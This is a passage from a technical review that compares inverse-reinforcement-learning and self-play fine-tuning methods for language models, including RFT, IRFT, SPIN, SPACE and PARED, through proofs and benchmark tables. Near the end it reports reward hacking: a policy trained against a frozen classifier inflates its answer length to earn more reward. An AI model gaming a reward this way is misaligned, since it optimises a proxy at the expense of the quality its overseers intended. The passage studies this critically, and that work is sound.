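If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where a further round of online training added about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human judgements with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model for ROUGE-L has to encode the reference summary, and a policy that encoded it could output it directly. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

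These experiments trained the reward model on human judgements of which of two summaries was better, so they support RFT only indirectly. In RFT, the rejected answer always comes from the model, and the simplest reward that fits such data might just detect the model's style. Training against that reward would make the policy sound more like the demonstrators without necessarily improving its advice.

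In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of the explanation. They studied why implicit rewards often rank answers less accurately than separate reward models trained on the same preferences. One proposed reason is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start), which are hard to find but easy to check. A one-billion-parameter model used as an implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but could not generate any valid routes.

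Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit reward models relying more on an answer's exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave that of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, whereas a separate reward model uses an internal representation that paraphrases tend to share. In their tests, separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. RFT may therefore have an advantage over IRFT even where recognising a good answer is no easier than writing one.

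### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, both algorithms satisfy

minimum over all steps of E‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ O(1/√(TK) + 1/T)

where ℓ is the outer objective. The left side is the expected squared length of the gradient at the flattest point that training reaches. A small value means that the parameters are near a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective appreciably. Such a point need not be a good solution, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the policy converges to. For IRFT, ℓ is the SFT objective written in the same parameters, so its stationary points are also those of SFT.

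The 1/T term accounts for old samples. When T = 1, this term is a constant that longer training cannot reduce, so the theorem gives no useful bound for the single round of RFT that Li and colleagues ran, or for one iteration of SPIN. The theorem also applies to the gradient in Lemma 3.2, which lacks the log-sigmoid used in the IRFT experiments.

The proof assumes that answer probabilities stay above some positive minimum, and the constants in the bound grow rapidly as that minimum shrinks. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The constants are therefore enormous for text of ordinary length.

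The proof also appears to underestimate how far the model moves within a round. If each gradient has length at most G and the step size is η, then k steps can move the parameters as far as kηG. The square of that distance is k²η²G², but the proof uses kη²G². With the larger figure, the second term of the bound becomes K/T, and the theorem no longer supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that a large K does not harm convergence.

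### When the model's answers resemble the demonstrations

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identify an instability in SPIN. As the model improves, its answers come to resemble the demonstrations, and the difference that drives training shrinks. In the extreme case where the self-generated answer is identical to the demonstration, the difference D in implicit rewards is zero for any policy, so the loss is always log 2 and every policy is optimal.

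A model can match the experts' distribution while its individual samples still differ from the demonstrations. Because the log-sigmoid loss is convex, its average is then lowest when D is zero for every pair, which leaves the policy unchanged. The loss is completely uninformative only in the narrower case where the two answers are the same for every prompt, though sampling noise may hide the useful signal well before that.

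In the SPACE experiments, the demonstrations became less likely during SPIN training, whereas SFT trains the model to make them more likely. Their implicit reward fell, and the margin over self-generated answers grew only because the reward of those answers fell faster.

A related problem is that an answer can have a higher implicit reward than another and still be less likely. If training raises a demonstration's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers a self-generated answer's from 0.20 to 0.10, the demonstration has the higher implicit reward, but the model is still five times as likely to give the self-generated answer. *Triplets* reports this kind of mismatch in nearly half of the samples after SPIN's first iteration.

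SPACE replaces the comparison with separate classifications of each answer as real or generated, a technique known as noise contrastive estimation. With equal numbers of both, its loss is

−log σ(r(x, y)) − log σ(−r(x, ỹ))

where r is the implicit reward relative to the previous model. If the two answers are identical, this loss is lowest at r = 0, so it still favours leaving that answer's probability unchanged. Wang and colleagues proved that minimising the SPACE loss recovers the experts' distribution and that later iterations preserve it. SFT has the same ideal solution, so any advantage of SPACE must come from limited data or incomplete training.

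*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) instead changes the regularisation to use the chi-squared divergence. In its experiments, this kept rewards smaller and gradients steadier than in SPIN.

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets*, adds an answer y₀ from the initial model and removes the reference model from the loss:

−log σ(α log[π(y|x)/π(ỹ|x)]) − λ log σ(α log[π(ỹ|x)/π(y₀|x)])

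α scales the log-probabilities and λ weights the added comparison. The comparison with y₀ still provides a signal when ỹ and y are identical, and the training score is now the log-probability used for generation. But without a reference model, the first term no longer preserves the experts' proportions once the model has matched them. It is lowest when all the experts' answers are equally likely, so it would move a 70:30 split between the apology and the promise towards 50:50. T-SPIN therefore has a different target from SFT, and the theory gives no reason to think that target is better.

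## How much did the trained models improve?

Li and colleagues tested RFT and IRFT on different data and with different measures, so their 2024 results don't show which works better. The results can be used to compare both methods with SFT, and IRFT also with SPIN.

### RFT on a small dialogue model

The RFT experiment used Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, and Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two answers. Li and colleagues first ran SFT for ten passes over the 160,000 preferred answers and kept the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. They then scored the data with Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring examples. They trained one copy of that checkpoint on these examples with SFT and another with RFT. On test prompts, the RFT model's answers had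 a higher average Beaver score than the SFT model's, and they also scored higher more often when compared prompt by prompt.

Beaver both selected the training examples and scored the outputs. SFT and RFT used the same 10,000 examples, but RFT's reward model learned to distinguish those examples from the model's own answers. It probably picked up some of Beaver's preferences, including any mistaken ones, and PPO then optimised for them. RFT did better than SFT by Beaver's standard, but without human ratings or a second judge, it is unclear whether people would prefer its answers.

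Li and colleagues also tested whether training on preferred answers alone teaches a model to tell them from rejected ones. For held-out Anthropic-HH pairs, they computed the gap log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). The SFT model gave the rejected answer the higher probability, while the RFT and IRFT models favoured the preferred one. The gap depends partly on which answer is longer, because each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability and the measure doesn't adjust for length.

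### IRFT on benchmark tests

For IRFT, Li and colleagues used 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six automatic tests. These cover science questions (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), general knowledge (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The main runs started from a version of Zephyr-7B that had already been through SFT and scored 59.48. The fairest comparison is between runs that made the same number of passes over the data:

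| Method | Average after two passes | Average after four passes |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, five chunks of data | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| IRFT, eight chunks of data | 59.85 | 60.25 |

In the paper, the five-chunk runs are labeled T = 5 and T = 10, and the eight-chunk runs T = 8 and T = 16. With five chunks, IRFT leads SPIN by 0.39 points after two passes and by 0.01 after four, but with eight chunks it trails SPIN at both stages. Li and colleagues nevertheless wrote that every iteration of their algorithm outperformed every iteration of SPIN.

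The tables have no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 32% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which alone is enough to move the six-test average by 0.2. The gains are also uneven. In the two-pass run with five chunks, TruthfulQA rose from 34.07 to 39.99, which accounts for 80% of the total improvement, while GSM8K and MMLU fell slightly. Two more passes lowered TruthfulQA to 36.84 and raised GSM8K by three points.

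On Pythia-1.4B, the differences were even smaller. SFT left the average at its starting value of 37.27. The best IRFT run reached 37.69, but it used four passes, compared with two for SFT. After two passes, IRFT scored 37.36 or 37.43, depending on the number of chunks, and SPIN scored 37.35.

The main Zephyr comparison has no SFT run because Li and colleagues expected further SFT to harm a model that had already had it. They did include one in a second set of experiments with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training small matrices added to them. In those experiments, further SFT raised the average score to 59.86, while SPIN reached 60.13 and IRFT with T = 5 reached 60.87. IRFT's one-point lead over SFT is the paper's clearest benchmark evidence for the method, though TruthfulQA again accounts for about three fifths of the difference.

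Li and colleagues also tested the LoRA models' implicit reward by using it to rank pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 preference labels that the models had not been trained on. The preferred answer ranked higher in 42.6% of pairs for SFT, 42.8% for SPIN and 55.6% for IRFT. Guessing would give 50%, so IRFT's implicit reward ranks answers slightly better than chance, and the other two do worse than chance. One possible cause is answer length, since the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token.

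### Why the SPIN scores differ from SPIN's own paper

Chen and colleagues reported much larger gains for SPIN on nominally the same model. Their average score rose by 8.63% of its starting value, compared with at most 2.66% in the 2024 IRFT experiments. Li and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. The 8.63% gain came from SPIN's fourth iteration, after more training than any of their own runs. They also believed that Chen and colleagues had started from an unfinished version of the model, because the SPIN paper appeared on 2 January 2024 and the final weights on 10 January. SPIN's largest gain was on GSM8K, from 26.76 to 35.10, but the finished model already scored 31.92 before any further training.

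Their own check only partly supports the second reason. With the same evaluation software, the newer version scored 34.19 on GSM8K and the older one 26.23. But the newer version's six-test average was lower, at 57.85 compared with 58.54, so it left at least as much room for improvement overall. The check also used different variants of ARC and TruthfulQA from the main experiments, so its averages don't match the 59.48 given above.

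### Two rounds with a separate reward model

Li and colleagues ran RFT for only one round. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, from the same group, reports two rounds of explicit inverse reinforcement learning on Mistral-7B, using essentially the RFT procedure. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, and the policy and reward model both started from a checkpoint already trained on that dataset with SFT.

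They measured the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations covering writing, reasoning, mathematics, coding and other subjects, with scores out of ten:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
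| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

The second round of IRL added 0.27 points, which supports refreshing the reward. SPIN's second round left the model scoring far below where it started, although a second round of SPIN had improved Zephyr-7B in 2024. The drop looks more like an unstable run than a typical result, so it is a poor baseline. After one round each, IRL led by 0.17 points, and the whole lead came from the second turn of the conversations.

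With only 80 conversations and no error bars, a difference that small could be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a model that received further SFT, so any extra training might have produced some of the improvement over the starting point.

The group's Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) adds preference pairs to the reward step. Its reward model averaged 72.63% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better answer, compared with 71.15% for one trained on preference pairs alone.

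### SPIN and its successors against SFT

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, compared SPIN with several methods designed to fix its instability. They did not test RFT or IRFT with several rounds per pass, but the experiment bears on whether contrasting demonstrations with self-generated answers beats SFT. Each method trained Zephyr-7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples for five iterations of two passes, generating new answers for each iteration. The SFT baseline used the full set of 200,000 examples. The scores are averages over ten tests, several of them harder than those on the 2024 list:

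| Method | Demonstrations | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before this training | – | 38.35 |
| SFT | 200,000 | 41.99 |
| SPIN | 50,000 | 41.17 |
| SPACE | 50,000 | 42.40 |
| T-SPIN | 50,000 | 43.56 |
| IRIS | 50,000 | 44.57 |

SPIN scored below SFT in Liao and colleagues' own figures, although they write that all the self-play methods beat SFT. SPIN peaked at its third iteration and then declined. SFT had four times as many demonstrations, so the result shows only that SPIN could not make up for having fewer, not that it would lose with equal data.

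IRIS, their own method, scores demonstrations and self-generated answers in separate terms, as SPACE does. It also weights some examples more than others, and adjusts how unequal the weights are based on how much the two kinds of answer still differ. With 26,000 demonstrations and two iterations, it scored 42.53, already higher than SFT with 200,000 demonstrations. About two fifths of its final lead over SFT came from IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions, where the score rose from 20.07 to 30.82.

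The same work offers some support for generating answers more often, which is the main change IRFT makes to SPIN. When Liao and colleagues trained IRIS for five passes on its first set of self-generated answers, the average levelled off near 42.1. When they instead generated a new set after two passes and trained for two more, the average reached 43.1. The new iteration also reset the weighting of examples, so the new answers may not account for the whole gain. The experiment compared generating new answers every two passes with never generating new ones, so it did not test IRFT's practice of refreshing them within a pass.

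### Offline imitation and a fixed implicit reward

Other experiments test reward learning from demonstrations with algorithms other than RFT and IRFT. An early example, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024), compared SFT with two older IRL methods on T5 and PaLM 2 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks included summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems.

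One of the methods, GAIL, resembles RFT in training a classifier to separate demonstrations from the model's answers while the model learns to fool it. To keep it stable, Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start from an SFT checkpoint and add the SFT loss to the objective. The other, IQLearn, needs no self-generated answers in the version they mainly used. For each token a in a demonstration, following the text s, it minimises the average of

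−log π(a|s) + λ[ v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′) ]²

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is a penalty in which v(s) estimates the value of the text so far, s′ is the text after adding the token, and γ discounts later values. The penalty is zero when each token's log-probability equals γv(s′) − v(s), which ties each token choice to what follows. Setting λ to zero gives SFT.

The IRL methods matched or slightly beat SFT on task scores and produced more varied answers. IQLearn did this using only the demonstrations, so these gains did not depend on contrasting the demonstrations with the model's own answers. The models are small by current standards, and the tasks have reference answers, unlike open-ended chat.

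Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, instead took a reward from two existing models. They ran SFT on a pre-trained model and used the log-ratio between the SFT model's probability and the pre-trained model's as a fixed reward. This is an implicit reward with the pre-trained model as the reference. PPO then trained the SFT model further on prompts from UltraFeedback, for which it needed no demonstrated answers. On Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues averaged four tests:

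| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 21.81 |
| SFT, two passes | 29.96 |
| SFT, six passes | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 28.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 |

The SFT model trained for six passes did much worse than the one trained for two, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain from PPO. SPIN again did worse than SFT, even though the text describes it as an improvement.

About three fifths of Self-Rewarding PPO's lead over SFT came from AlpacaEval, which measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The raw win rate rose from 4.60% to 13.23%. Corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, it rose from 8.95% to 12.47%, so longer answers explain part of the gain. Scores on mathematics and graduate-level science questions rose by less than half a point each.

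### A reward built from eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with SFT. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers using only these numbers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to an answer being a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to increase this reward, with the usual KL penalty, while the classifier keeps retraining on recent answers. PARED alternates between updating the reward and the policy, as RFT does in theory, but its reward model is far simpler.

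The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Anthropic-HH prompts, with demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the answers with those of the original model. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the test with fewer demonstrations, with another model (Gemma 3-4B) and with UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, leaving out ties:

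| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 66.6 |

PARED after SFT beat SFT alone in all four settings. In the main setting, the 95% confidence intervals were 83.0–88.2 for PARED after SFT and 75.7–81.9 for SFT alone, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which test prompts were sampled. When PARED replaced SFT, it did clearly worse than SFT in the main setting but clearly better on UltraFeedback.

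The main setting included a DPO baseline that contrasted demonstrations with saved answers from the policy, a method close to one iteration of SPIN. After SFT, it won 82.0% of comparisons, and its interval (78.9–84.7) overlaps PARED's. Without SFT, it won only 46.9%.

Besides demonstrations, PARED also uses helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from another model. To test whether those ratings alone explained the gain, Wiliński and colleagues trained the SFT model to maximise the average of the ratings. The resulting model won 73.8% of comparisons, less than SFT alone. On Gemma, however, the same training won 75.9% and beat PARED by 14 points.

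The last comparison is relevant to RFT's single round. When the classifier was trained once and then frozen, the policy learned to write longer answers because they earned more reward. Average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The frozen classifier eventually scored the policy's answers as more expert-like than the real demonstrations, but the win rate was only 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the classifier was continually retrained. Removing length from the eight features almost closed the gap, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen classifier and 84.6% for the retrained one.
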